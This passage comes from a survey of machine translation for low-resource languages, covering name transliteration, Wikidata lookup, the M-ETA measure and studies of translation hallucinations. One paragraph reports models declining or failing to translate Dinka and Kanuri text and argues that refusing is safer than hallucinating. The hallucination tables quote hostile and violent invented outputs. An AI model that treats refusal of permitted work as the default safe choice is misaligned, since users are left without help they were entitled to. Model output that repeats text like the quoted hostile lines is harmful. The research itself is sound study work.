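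This result is far better than the Amharic examples suggest, but it covers only copying, the simplest treatment, because the sample excludes every name that the translator changed. It therefore doesn't test whether the model changes names when it should. The model's handling of legal terms suggests that it often copies when it shouldn't. In 50 of 230 test sentences it kept an English legal term where the translator had used a Mizo word, and it made the opposite error in only 19. Some of the success with names may come from a general tendency to leave English words unchanged.

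A shared alphabet doesn't guarantee success either. Efik also uses Latin letters, and mT5-small could have copied "Otu".

### Transliteration from 500 names

For languages in other scripts, one remedy is a small separate model that does nothing but transliterate. Such models used to need 5,000 to 10,000 pairs of names, which researchers usually took from links between Wikipedia articles in different languages. Upadhyay and colleagues counted only 24 languages with more than 5,000 personal names of this kind, but 56 with more than 500. They therefore designed a method that starts from 500 pairs:

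1. Train a first, weak model on the 500 pairs.
2. Run it on a long list of words in the foreign script and collect its best English guesses for each.
3. Keep a guess only if it appears in a dictionary of about a million English names, the model gives it a high enough probability, and its length is plausible.
4. Add the surviving pairs to the original 500, train a new model, and repeat until accuracy stops rising.

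A weak model makes many mistakes, but the dictionary catches most of them because few happen to spell a real name. The table shows how often the model's first choice matched the reference exactly.

| Source language | 500 pairs | 500 pairs, repeated training | 10,000 to 14,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 37.7% | 50.3% | 52.4% |
| Hindi | 29.1% | 40.1% | 42.8% |
| Kannada | 27.7% | 35.1% | 38.9% |
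| Hebrew | 16.2% | 22.8% | 23.4% |
| Tamil | 11.5% | 17.8% | 20.5% |
| Average | 24.4% | 33.2% | 35.6% |

The repeated training makes up for most of the accuracy lost to a shortage of data. But even with the full data, the model fails to match about two in three names exactly, partly because the scripts leave out information. Tamil has a single letter for the sounds *ta*, *da*, *tha* and *dha*, so Hartley and Hardley look identical in Tamil, and Hebrew often omits vowels. More training on isolated names can't recover this information, although the rest of the sentence sometimes could.

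The starting pairs take little time to collect. One person produced about 600 for Armenian in four hours, and another produced about 500 for Punjabi in five. After repeated training, the models reached 55.8 percent for Armenian and 44.5 percent for Punjabi.

Upadhyay and colleagues used the model to find the right knowledge base entry for names in Tigrinya text, which was their closest practical test to translation. They didn't connect it to a translation system. Tigrinya Wikipedia had fewer than 200 articles, so they started from 1,000 pairs in Amharic, which uses the same script. The correct entry was among the top 20 candidates for 46.2 percent of names, compared with 31.4 percent when they searched only for an exact match. A translation system using such a model would still need a way to identify which words are names.

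### Name lists from the Bible

For most of the world's languages, Wikipedia offers fewer than 500 names. Many of these languages have a Bible translation, which contains many names at known positions in the text. Severini, Imani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Broad Coverage Named Entity Resource*, used these translations to extract 674,493 names in 1,340 languages, about 500 per language.

The method matches names by verse number. If "Timothy" occurs in certain English verses, its counterpart should occur in the same verses of the other language and almost nowhere else. The method searches for strings of letters with that pattern, so it works even for languages written without spaces between words. It then trains a transliteration model on these rough pairs and uses the model to pick the best match for each name, including names that occur only once.

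In all 13 languages tested, the method beat an earlier one based on word alignment. Annotators checked about 60 names per language. They did not have to know the languages because they compared spellings in Latin letters, and they agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.73).

A list of biblical names won't help directly with names like Gojam or Xi Jinping. It could supply the few hundred name pairs that a transliteration model needs. However, many biblical names reached these languages through missionaries' spelling conventions, which may not suit the names of modern politicians or villages. Severini and colleagues tested the lists for extending a knowledge base and building bilingual dictionaries, but not for translation.

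### Measuring names with M-ETA

Transliteration can't produce *Il Giovane Holden* from *The Catcher in the Rye*. The translator has to know the Italian title or look it up. Conia, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs*, built a test of about 58,000 short English questions with translations into ten languages, each question containing a name of this sort. They also introduced a measure called M-ETA, for Manual Entity Translation Accuracy. People list every acceptable form of each name in the target language, and M-ETA is the share of names for which the translation contains one of them:

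M-ETA = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[translation i contains a name from Aᵢ], for i = 1 to N

N is the number of names, and Aᵢ is the set of acceptable forms of name i. An Italian question about *Il prendisole nella segale* would score zero, however good the rest of the sentence was.

The same test became the basis of a 2025 competition, which Conia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 2*, describe. SemEval is a yearly series of contests in language processing. About 50 teams took part in this one, and the organisers ranked them by a combination of M-ETA and COMET, the neural estimate of overall quality:

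overall score = 2 · COMET · M-ETA / (COMET + M-ETA)

This average stays low if either part is low. A system for Spanish in *VerbaNexAI at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (Peña Gnecco, Martinez Santos and Puertas, 2025) scored 87.1 on COMET but only 24.6 on M-ETA, so its overall score was 38.4 and it ranked last among 34 systems.

The ten target languages are Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Thai and Turkish. Conia and colleagues describe them as mostly high- to medium-resource. None belongs to the Niger-Congo family, which includes Efik, isiZulu and Yoruba. The organisers chose names whose English form, even when translated word for word, shares less than half its characters with the French, German, Italian and Spanish forms. Half are names of artworks, books, films and television series, and only 11 percent are names of people. The competition therefore tests knowledge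 of established names and provides little evidence of whether a model can recognise and spell an unfamiliar surname.

### Looking names up in Wikidata

Conia and colleagues also built a system that looks names up in Wikidata, a public database with names for millions of people, places and works in many languages. A retriever converts the English question into a vector and compares it with vectors made from each entry's name and short description. The description helps to distinguish entries with the same name, such as a book and its film. The system then adds the English and target-language names of the three closest entries to the end of the question, and also gives the entries' vectors directly to the decoder. Fine-tuning teaches the translation model to use these names and vectors.

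With the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200, the lookup raised average M-ETA from 17.9 to 41.1, compared with 25.3 for GPT-4. Thai improved most, from 1.8 to 39.6. Scores on general translation tests didn't fall, so the lookup apparently does little harm to sentences without difficult names.

Another way to use Wikidata is to train on its names. In *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, Abubakar, Abdulkadir and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an NLLB-200 model of the same size on the competition's training data and up to 4,587 names with their Wikidata translations. The table compares M-ETA scores for the two approaches in the six languages the paper covered, and includes the paper's result for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

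| Target language | NLLB-200, fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with Wikidata names | With Wikidata lookup | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 20.5 | 20.6 | 50.6 | 32.7 |
| French | 24.7 | 22.9 | 39.8 | 38.8 |
| German | 19.6 | 20.9 | 36.5 | 38.2 |
| Italian | 26.4 | 27.3 | 47.5 | 40.3 |
| Japanese | 8.4 | 12.7 | 42.2 | 35.1 |
| Spanish | 31.5 | 32.8 | 47.8 | 47.9 |

The first and third columns come from Conia and colleagues and the other two from Abubakar and colleagues, so the training and test sets may differ slightly, but the contrast is large. Training on a few thousand names hardly changed the result, while looking names up roughly doubled it. This makes sense, because learning one film's Italian title doesn't help a model translate the title of the next. Peña Gnecco and colleagues trained on 240,432 pairs from Wikidata and still translated only a quarter of the names correctly,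 though with a different model.

Many errors remain after lookup. The retriever's first choice was right for 85.9 percent of the questions, and its top three included the right entry for 92.1 percent. Supplying the correct entry every time raised M-ETA by only 11.6 percent, so the model still missed about half the names. Most of the remaining failures therefore happen after retrieval, when the decoder receives the right name but writes something else. Constrained decoding, which forced legal terms into the Nheengatu translations, might help, but it could cause the same repetition.

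Other systems depend on software that first marks the names in a sentence. In *silp_nlp at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, Singh, Goyal and Tiwary (2025) combined such software with GPT-4o and NLLB-200 and found that the results depended heavily on how well the software recognised names. This is a serious obstacle for languages that have no such software, but it matters less for translation out of English, where the software only has to work on English.

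### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Gundam, Marri and colleagues (2025), in *Zero at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, used no name database. They translated the competition's English sentences with Google Translate, then trained the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200 on the output with LoRA, separately for each language. The overall score was highest for Turkish and Spanish (both 46.5) and lowest for Thai (13.8) and Chinese (8.4).

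Gundam and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improves the translation of names, but they report no score for NLLB-200 before fine-tuning, so the size of any improvement is unknown. The closest comparison is with the NLLB-200 tested by Abubakar and colleagues, which has an average overall score of 35.9 in the six languages both teams tested. Gundam and colleagues' version, fine-tuned with LoRA, averages 38.7. It scores higher in Arabic, German and Japanese and lower in the other three. Gemini 1.5 Flash averages 54.1.

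The researchers acknowledge that the approach also passes on Google Translate's mistakes with names. Training treats names like any other words, so it penalizes a wrong title no more than any other few wrong words. In one of their examples, the fine-tuned model produced an otherwise good French question but left the title of the 1972 film *Taming of the Fire* in English instead of using the French title, *Dompter le feu*.

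### Names that no list contains

Name lists and databases are more likely to include well-known names. Conia and colleagues included only names with both a Wikidata entry and a Wikipedia page, and many local people and places have neither.

*When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (Bae, Kil and colleagues, 2026) studies the daily journal of Korea's royal secretariat, which covers 1623 to 1910 and is written in classical Chinese characters. Only 37.4 percent of it has been translated into modern Korean. Korean has plenty of text, but the names in the journal are rare, and many characters have more than one reading. As an ordinary word, 沈 is read *chim*, "to sink", but as a surname it is read Sim. A program that converts characters one by one therefore turns the name of the minister Sim Yeol into "Chim-yeol".

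The researchers put Korean readings of the names into the prompts of four language models. Archives that do this often have no expert answer key, so they score the output against the same list. A model told to write "Chim-yeol" then earns a point for obeying. With Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the score depended greatly on which names counted:

| Names scored | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Names supplied in the prompt | 94.4% |
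| All names marked by historians | 76.5% |
| Names marked by historians but not supplied | 34.8% |
| The same unsupplied names, with a plain prompt | 34.2% |

The gain on supplied names is probably mostly real, because the supplied readings match the published human translation 97.8 percent of the time. None of the four models improved on the other names, and the largest model's accuracy on them fell slightly but significantly. Nearly a third of the names that historians had marked were missing from the prompts. These mostly belong to obscure people, whose names a model is least likely to have learned.

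## Hallucinated content, its forms and frequency

Errors like "William group" and "Gujarat" keep some trace of the name in the source. Translation models also produce phrases and whole sentences that have no basis in the source, which researchers call hallucinations. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 translated a sentence about time limits on surveillance from Kanuri, a language spoken around Lake Chad, the English began "The people have ten fingers and ten toes".

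### What counts as a hallucination

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) defines a hallucination as a translation containing content detached from the source. Detachment is a matter of degree, so it helps to compare hallucinations with milder errors.

| Error | Source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | A basket of tomatoes (Efik) | A basket of yams |
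| Omission | *The Lion King*, given as an example (Arabic) | No mention of the film |
| Added phrase | "Its" missile programme (English) | North Korea's missile programme (Dutch) |
| Detached hallucination | Time limits on surveillance (Kanuri) | Ten fingers and ten toes |
| Oscillatory hallucination | A question about symptoms (English) | "Wadi dum", over and over (Fulfulde) |

A wrong word still corresponds to something in the source, and an omission adds nothing. An added phrase has no counterpart in the source, but the rest of the sentence still translates it. In a detached hallucination, little or nothing in the output corresponds to the source.

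The Dutch example comes from *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* by Vasileva and Sim (2026), who work for the translation software company Language Weaver. They sort added content into four grades: endless repetition, output that is almost entirely new, a translation with extra chunks, and a largely correct translation with a couple of extra words. The North Korea addition belongs to the mildest grade, which is the hardest to detect because the extra words fit the sentence well. Some additions are good practice, such as spelling out an acronym that readers may not know.

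Small additions also occur in translations between high-resource languages. Vasileva and Sim found them in 22 of 197 English-to-Italian translations that professional translators had annotated, though the set is too small to give a reliable rate. Most of the hallucination rates below cover only the severe grades.

It can also be hard to tell a hallucination from a bad mistranslation. In one translation from Lingala, a Central African language, Pakistan planned to launch "its own person into space with China". The reference translation is about Pakistan's decision not to evacuate its citizens from China. Both countries and the idea of people leaving somewhere appear in the output, so this is probably a string of wrong words rather than an invention.

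### Testing for repetition

Detached hallucinations are often fluent, so a reader who doesn't know the source language may have no reason to doubt them. Oscillatory hallucinations, which wrongly repeat words or phrases, are much easier to notice. They are also easy to count automatically. Guerreiro and colleagues find the most frequent four-word sequence in the output and the most frequent one in the source, then compare the two counts. They flag the translation if

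max C(g, output) − max C(g, source) ≥ 2

where C(g, text) is the number of times the four-word sequence g occurs in a text, and each maximum is over all the sequences in that text.

For example, the French source sentence "L'hôpital a ouvert un nouveau service" ("The hospital opened a new ward") repeats no four-word sequence, so the highest count for any such sequence is 1.

| Output | Highest count | Difference | Flagged? |
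|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital opened a new ward. | 1 | 0 | No |
| The hospital opened a new ward in the new ward in the new ward. | 2 | 1 | No |
| The hospital opened a new ward in the new ward in the new ward in the new ward. | 3 | 2 | Yes |

The second output is clearly faulty but passes, so the test misses short loops. The comparison with the source keeps the test from flagging translations of text that itself repeats, such as a song with a refrain. As a further safeguard, the researchers skip any translation that scores above 9 on spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts subword tokens.

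To detect detached hallucinations, they estimate the source contribution, the share of each prediction attributable to the source text, and flag translations where it is unusually low. A translation can fail both tests.

### Hallucinations after a small change to the input

A model that translates a sentence reasonably well sometimes hallucinates when the same sentence contains a typing mistake. Guerreiro and colleagues tested this with translation from English into 31 languages. They took the best-translated fifth of the sentences that every model had translated acceptably, then misspelled a few words, capitalised a few, or added a common word at the start. They counted a translation as a hallucination if the change lowered its score from above 9 spBLEU to below 3.

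The March 2023 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, hallucinated when translating some sentences that contained a stray word. One sentence said that Italian is the everyday language of most people who work in a certain state. With a stray "or" in front, ChatGPT's Croatian translation was about "mysterious figures who hide behind the Spartacist Alliance". Given a sentence about the history of Luxembourg with a stray "it", ChatGPT responded in Vietnamese that English can't be translated into Vietnamese. Asking again usually produced a proper translation.

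Such collapses were rare. The three versions of M2M-100 collapsed on an average of 0.08 to 0.30 percent of sentences for low-resource languages, or at most about one in 340, and on none for high-resource languages. The quality of the original translation hardly predicted which sentences would collapse, with correlations between −0.02 and −0.05. Correlations are bound to be small for such a rare event, but a model that translates one sentence well can evidently still fail on a near-identical one.

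More than 85 percent of these outputs would also count as detached or oscillatory. Most of the others are serious mistranslations, copies of the source, or text in the wrong language.

### How often M2M-100 hallucinates

Guerreiro and colleagues made the first broad measurement of hallucinations on ordinary, unaltered text. Earlier studies had used small models trained on one high-resource language pair, but theirs covered over 100 translation directions. The main test paired 32 languages with English, in both directions, using 2,009 Wikipedia sentences. It compared three sizes of M2M-100 with SMaLL100, a small model trained to imitate the largest of them.

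| Model | Parameters | Low-resource, mean | Low-resource, median | Mid-resource, mean | High-resource, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100 | 418 million | 15.2% | 2.9% | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| M2M-100 | 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 1.4% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| M2M-100 | 12 billion | 11.2% | 2.2% | 0.03% | 0% |
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The low-resource means are far higher than the medians, which shows that a few language pairs account for most of the hallucinations. There are 16 low-resource directions, so the smallest model's rates add up to about 243 percentage points (16 × 15.2). The eight lowest rates can't exceed the median, so they contribute at most about 23 points (8 × 2.9). The other eight must therefore average at least (243 − 23) / 8, or about 27 percent. The same calculation for the largest model gives at least 20 percent.

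Hardly any language pair actually has a hallucination rate of 11 to 15 percent. Half of the low-resource directions have rates of roughly 3 percent or less, while others have rates so high that the model is practically unusable. Larger models have lower mean rates, but the median falls and then rises as model size increases, so it is unclear whether a larger model helps with a typical low-resource pair.

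Among low-resource directions, M2M-100 tends to hallucinate more where its translations are worse, with correlations between −0.80 and −0.85 between its hallucination rate and COMET score. The largest model scores 35.2 spBLEU from English into Swahili but only 3.9 into Tamil, where it does worse than both smaller versions. Tamil is therefore probably one of the languages that raise the mean hallucination rate.

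The eight low-resource languages are Asturian, Azerbaijani, Croatian, Welsh, Occitan, Pashto, Swahili and Tamil. M2M-100's pretraining data included all of them. The results don't cover languages like Efik that appear only in fine-tuning data, and there is little reason to expect lower hallucination rates for those.

### Translation out of English

Models hallucinated more when they translated out of English than into it, averaged over all 32 languages.

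| Model | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| M2M-100, 418 million | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| M2M-100, 1.2 billion | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| M2M-100, 12 billion | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| SMaLL100 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The largest model's figure for translation into English is calculated from its other averages. Guerreiro and colleagues claim that larger versions of M2M-100 hallucinate less. In the table, this is true of translation out of English, but the average for translation into English rises slightly with model size. A few bad language pairs could explain the rise, as they do the high means.

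The kind of hallucination also depends on the translation direction and the language. Over 90 percent of the hallucinations in the wrong language occurred in translation out of English. When models translated into English from mid- and high-resource languages, nearly all their hallucinations were repetitive. In low-resource pairs, repetition was less common and detached output, which readers are less likely to notice, was more common.

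SMaLL100 hallucinated much less than the model it was trained to imitate. Its training sampled every translation direction equally, and its decoder has three layers instead of twelve. Both differences may make it rely more on the source text. Its translations can still be poor, however. From English into Welsh, it scored 9.4 spBLEU, while the largest M2M-100 scored 26.5.

The pattern was similar in 25 directions that don't involve English. M2M-100's average hallucination rates for the low-resource directions in this group ranged from 6.6 to 12.6 percent. The worst directions had little or no parallel training data, such as Romanian to Armenian and Afrikaans to Zulu, where the 1.2-billion-parameter model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations.

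### Toxic output and medical text

Some hallucinations are also offensive. Guerreiro and colleagues searched the hallucinated output for words on the toxicity lists that the NLLB-200 team published. They found toxic text mainly in translation out of English, and almost only in low-resource languages. More than one in eight Tamil hallucinations contained toxic text.

Different versions of M2M-100 produced the same toxic passages, each in response to several unrelated sentences. Larger versions didn't reliably produce fewer such passages, and SMaLL100 reproduced some of them word for word. The repetition suggests that the models memorised the passages from their training data.

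The models did not hallucinate more often on medical text. The researchers tested nine languages on TICO-19, a collection of COVID-19 material that includes research papers and public announcements. For the low-resource languages, the smallest M2M-100 model hallucinated in 6.3 percent of medical sentences and 7.8 percent of Wikipedia sentences. The largest did so in 0.6 and 1.0 percent, respectively.

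Only two of the nine languages, Pashto and Swahili, are low-resource, so this is a fairly narrow test. The model was also trained on billions of sentences about many subjects. Earlier studies of small models trained on a single field found that unfamiliar subjects did increase hallucination. The Limbum model, fine-tuned mostly on a New Testament, may be more like those small models.

### Pandemic text in 2026

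The 2023 rates apply to M2M-100, which few people would now choose. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), the source of the earlier examples of "sugar" for diabetes and "bone of death" for osteonecrosis, gives more recent evidence. The University of Washington team tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, three GPT models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 2,100 test sentences of TICO-19, translating between English and 36 languages in both directions. The general language models were smaller or older than the best available, and the two GPT-5.4 models ran with reasoning switched off.

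Bansal and colleagues classed a system as usable for a language if it scored above 30 BLEU and 45 chrF++, and as borderline if it passed only one threshold. Every system was usable for the high-resource languages. Dinka and Kanuri were among the five languages with no usable system in either direction. The table gives their scores for translation into English.

| System | Dinka, BLEU | Dinka, chrF++ | Kanuri, BLEU | Kanuri, chrF++ |
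|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 14.3 | 33.6 | 24.5 | 46.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 11.5 | 30.7 | 12.3 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.4 | 18.7 | 12.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0 | 17.5 | 8.6 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 7.3 | 21.8 |

Translation out of English was worse still. The best BLEU score was 4.5 for Dinka and 5.3 for Kanuri, both from Google Translate.

The GPT models' scores for Dinka understate the quality of their translations. OpenAI's content filter blocked 28 percent of GPT-5.4's output and 34 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's, and the researchers scored blocked sentences as blank. With those sentences excluded, both models score about 27 chrF++. It isn't clear whether the filter was reacting to hateful hallucinations or misjudging harmless text.

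The gaps in the table reflect a different kind of failure, in which the model produces no translation. Claude declined to translate 62 percent of the Dinka sentences into English, usually explaining that it lacked reliable knowledge of the language. Gemini returned nothing for 79 percent of the English sentences it was asked to translate into Kanuri. A refusal doesn't help a nurse communicate with a patient, but it is safer than a confident hallucination because the nurse knows to look for another way.

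In the study's small human evaluation, four people compared 42 of Gemini's translations from Dinka with the English references and gave the lowest rating to between 38 and 60 percent of them, depending on the rater. That rating covers hallucinations, misleading mistranslations and output in the wrong language, so these figures are an upper limit on the hallucination rate, which the study doesn't measure. The share with the lowest rating was 7 percent for Gemini's translations from Lingala and never above 2.4 percent for Hindi.

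### What the language models invented

Bansal and colleagues also read some of the language models' English output to identify the kinds of hallucination in it, an analysis they describe as preliminary. The analysis gives no frequencies and doesn't cover Google Translate or Microsoft Translator, so it can't show whether those two hallucinate less.

| Type | Subject of the reference | Output | Model and source language |
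|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated and hostile | Screening patients with a fever | People are lazy, foolish and full of hatred | GPT-5.4-mini, Dinka |
| Religious | "since you have a fever" | "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray" | GPT-4o, Nigerian Fulfulde |
| Translation with additions | Drive-in tests in large cities on 19 March | People had tests, and "were all remembered in prayer" | Gemini, Dinka |
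| Built on one word | Panama's rules on face masks | The Panama Papers and the hidden assets of the rich | Gemini, Kanuri |
| Violent | Antiseptic soap and its "killing action" | If nobody sick needs soap, "they should be killed immediately" | Gemini, Dinka |

The Panama example suggests how a hallucination can start. Gemini apparently recognised the country's name but little else in the Kanuri sentence, and the rest of its output is about a subject often mentioned with "Panama" in English text. The sentence about soap is harder to classify because the source also mentions soap, sickness and killing. The researchers list it as either a hallucination or a severe mistranslation.

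Religious content turned up often, probably because religious works make up much of the text available in these languages, though the study doesn't test this. Hallucinations were especially common in the conversational part of the test set, 104 lines from medical conversations. In the languages with the lowest scores, the output for this entire part was often invented.

An aid worker would probably realise that a prayer mat has nothing to do with the patient's question, so plausible errors are more dangerous. Gemini translated a Fulfulde sentence about ways to measure mortality as one about "tricks" for inflating the death toll. It translated a Dinka text as a statement that the World Health Organization had not yet approved masks against COVID-19, but the reference translation is about the organisation's advice on coveralls.

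The output from Fulfulde was better overall than that from Dinka or Kanuri, and many of its errors were ordinary wrong words. For example, Gemini repeatedly translated the word for "fever" as "frog". A consistent mistake like this produces absurd sentences, but it suggests the model was following the source and had learned the wrong meaning. The borderline output from Lingala and Oromo typically had even milder faults, such as simplified medical terms or an overly dramatic tone.

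General language models can evidently also fall into repetition loops when they are weak in the target language. In the study's translations into Nigerian Fulfulde, both GPT-4o and Claude sometimes did so, and Claude's version of a sentence about enzymes repeats *ko'e* more than a dozen times. This qualifies an earlier finding by Guerreiro and colleagues, who saw very few loops from ChatGPT and concluded that general language models fail differently from dedicated translation models.

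### Single words

Very short inputs also cause hallucinations. NLLB-200 tends to add invented content to a bare name, and Bapna and colleagues found something similar when they gave their model single words. It translated "blame" into Nigerian Pidgin as "blame wetin?", meaning "blame what?", and added the French word *dispositifs* in brackets to the Fulfulde translation of "devices". For "juvenile", it wrote a definition in Krio, the main common language of Sierra Leone, describing a child under 18.

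To see how common this was, the researchers translated 10,000 frequent words across 48 language pairs. The categories in the table can overlap.

| Feature of the output | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| More than one word | 66.2% | 6.2% |
| Identical to the output for another word | 26.5% | 21.1% |
| Copy of the input | 1.3% | 61.9% |
| Repeated characters | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| None of these | 17.4% | 14.7% |

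Not all of these outputs are wrong, since some English words need two words in another language and two synonyms can share a translation. But about a quarter of the outputs duplicated one another, which strongly suggests that the model was often writing something familiar instead of translating the word. The problem mainly affected languages with less training text. For Ilocano, which had more, the model usually gave one correct word.

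Bapna and colleagues think their training data contained too few short texts. Their model also had no label for the source language, so when translating into English it had to identify one language out of more than a thousand from a single word. That may be why it so often copied the word. Adding a full stop, which the researchers had found to improve translation in general, reduced copying into English from 62 to 47 percent. But it also raised the share of multi-word outputs from 6 to 17 percent, so some of the copies may have been replaced by unwanted extra words.

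### Eight systems on Sinhala

In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) translated 1,485 sentences from Sinhala, one of Sri Lanka's official languages, into English with eight systems. These included models from both families in the Efik study. They trained a detector to label each English word as faithful or hallucinated, and counted the translations with at least one hallucinated label. They also recorded the translation model's confidence and used a separate model to measure how similar the source and output were in meaning. The last column of the table counts translations that looked suspect on all three measures.

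| System | Flagged by the detector | Share | Suspect on all three measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, 600 million | 51 | 3.4% | 6 |
| NLLB-200, 1.3 billion | 70 | 4.7% | 7 |
| mBART-50, into English only | 93 | 6.3% | 5 |
| M2M-100, 1.2 billion | 129 | 8.7% | 23 |
| mBART-50, many languages | 140 | 9.4% | 14 |
| M2M-100, 418 million | 253 | 17.0% | 38 |
| mT5, fine-tuned for Sinhala | 329 | 22.2% | 109 |
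| OPUS-MT | 433 | 29.2% | 134 |

These shares aren't hallucination rates, and they aren't comparable with the 2023 figures for M2M-100. The detector was trained on artificial errors such as changed numbers, swapped names and antonyms, most of which count as wrong words under the definition used here. It also tends to flag harmless paraphrases, such as "stated" for "said", and pronouns that English needs but spoken Sinhala leaves out. Nobody has checked the flagged translations by hand.

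The ranking is more informative than the percentages. The fine-tuned mT5 had over six times as many flagged translations as the smaller NLLB-200, which is consistent with mT5's weaker performance on Efik. Tripling the size of M2M-100 roughly halved its number of flagged translations, but the larger NLLB-200 had slightly more than the smaller one. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke suggest that a model's family and training data matter more than its size.

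NLLB-200 may have had an advantage, however. The test sentences appear to come from web-mined data associated with the NLLB project, so the two NLLB models could have seen some of them in training. A fairer comparison would use newly translated sentences and have Sinhala speakers check the flagged output.

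## Why models produce content that is not in the source

The decoder chooses each word based on the source sentence and the words it has already written. If the source has too little influence, the decoder can continue fluently from its earlier words but write about something else. Researchers have linked this loss of influence to the usual training method and to several faults in the training data. But most of the controlled experiments used small models that translate between German and English, and only some of the findings have reappeared in large multilingual models.

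### How one wrong word leads to the next

Suppose a source sentence means "The teacher opened the window because it was hot", and the model has seen a lot of scripture. It has written "The teacher opened the". The source favours "window", but the English words so far favour "book". A simple way to combine the two is a weighted average, in which w is the weight of the source:

p(next word) = w · p(next word | source) + (1 − w) · p(next word | earlier words)

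Suppose the source alone gives "window" a probability of 0.9 and "book" 0.1, while the earlier words alone give them 0.2 and 0.8. The next word should be "because", and the alternative is "and", as in "and read". The source alone gives "because" 0.9, while the earlier words alone give it 0.5 after "window" and 0.1 after "book".

| Probability of | Source weight 0.7 | Source weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
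| "window" | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| "book" | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| "because", if the model wrote "window" | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| "because", if the model wrote "book" | 0.66 | 0.34 |

With a source weight of 0.7, the model writes "window", and even if it writes "book" instead, its next word is "because", which matches the source. With a weight of 0.3, it writes "book" and then "and". The first error causes the second, since the model would have written "because" after the correct word. Every further word about reading makes the model less likely to return to the window.

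A real decoder mixes the information in every layer, with a balance that changes from token to token, instead of averaging two finished predictions like this.

### Estimating the source contribution with ALTI+

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, developed a method called ALTI+ that estimates this balance for a real model. It works as follows:

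1. In each layer, a token's new vector is essentially a sum of parts, one from each token that supplied information. ALTI+ separates these parts.
2. It measures how close each part is to the whole vector and converts the result into a share.
3. It multiplies the shares along every path through the network from an input token to the prediction, then adds up the paths.
4. It adds the shares of all the source tokens. The total is the source contribution, and the rest belongs to the words already written.

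For a vector v with parts v₁, v₂ and so on, the share of part j in step 2 is

share(j) = max(0, ‖v‖ − ‖v − vⱼ‖) / Σₖ max(0, ‖v‖ − ‖v − vₖ‖)

where ‖…‖ is the sum of a vector's absolute values. Suppose v is (4, 2), made up of (3, 2) from a source word and (1, 0) from an earlier target word. The length of v is 6, and the two parts lie at distances of 1 and 5 from it. Their shares are therefore 5/6 and 1/6.

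ALTI+ can estimate how much the source mattered, but it leaves out the final step, in which the decoder turns its last vector into word probabilities. It therefore can't explain why one word was more probable than another.

To check the method, Ferrando and colleagues provoked hallucinations in a small German-to-English model by inserting a token for an unknown word into the translation. They counted a translation as a hallucination when its BLEU score fell from at least 20 to 3 or less. In those cases the source contribution fell sharply, as it should if the method works.

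They then applied ALTI+ to the smallest M2M-100. The source contribution was much lower for translation from English into Zulu and Xhosa than in the opposite direction. There was no such gap for translation between English and French or Spanish. They hypothesize that a half-written Zulu sentence affects the model much as the unknown token did, because the model was trained on so little Zulu. The model was trained on far more English, so it would be less likely to drift from the source when generating English. They add that this needs further research.

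Guerreiro and colleagues found the same imbalance in larger tests with 32 languages. For every language, the source text contributed less to the output in translations out of English than in translations into English. This matches the higher hallucination rates they measured out of English.

Part of the evidence is circular, however. Guerreiro and colleagues also used ALTI+ to find detached hallucinations, by flagging translations that scored as low as the bottom 0.02 percent on high-resource text, so these hallucinations have a low source contribution by definition. The provoked hallucinations are better evidence. So is an earlier study they cite, in which ALTI+ easily separated human-labelled hallucinations from other translations.

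Obeysekara and Jayatilleke instead emphasise the risk of translating into English, arguing that a model that processes Sinhala poorly can still produce confident-sounding English. Both explanations can hold, since a model can misinterpret the source or drift from it while generating the translation. But the averages for M2M-100 suggest that translating into a low-resource language is riskier, at least for languages the model was trained on.

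Models trained on more data also rely more on the source, as Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) found in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, using a forerunner of ALTI+. *Unveiling the Role of Pretraining in Direct Speech Translation* (2024) describes a later study of how this reliance develops. Early in training, a translation model mostly learns to write plausible target text and depends increasingly on the target words it has already written. Its reliance on the source grows later.

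This may be another reason why mT5 does worse than NLLB-200 after fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences. NLLB-200 has already gone through both stages in other languages, while mT5 was not trained to translate before fine-tuning, and the data may run out before the source gains enough influence on its output. Nobody appears to have measured the source contribution in either model for a language like Efik.

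### Training only on correct earlier words

In ordinary training, the decoder predicts each word of a human translation given the correct words before it. In use, it continues from its own words, which may be wrong. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A model trained only on correct earlier words can learn to rely on them too much.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether this leads to hallucinations. They trained a German-to-English model on medical text, then had it translate other medical text as well as computing manuals, laws, the Koran and film subtitles. Two native German speakers judged the output, counting a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. They found hallucinations in 1 to 2 percent of the medical translations and 33 to 35 percent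 of the rest.

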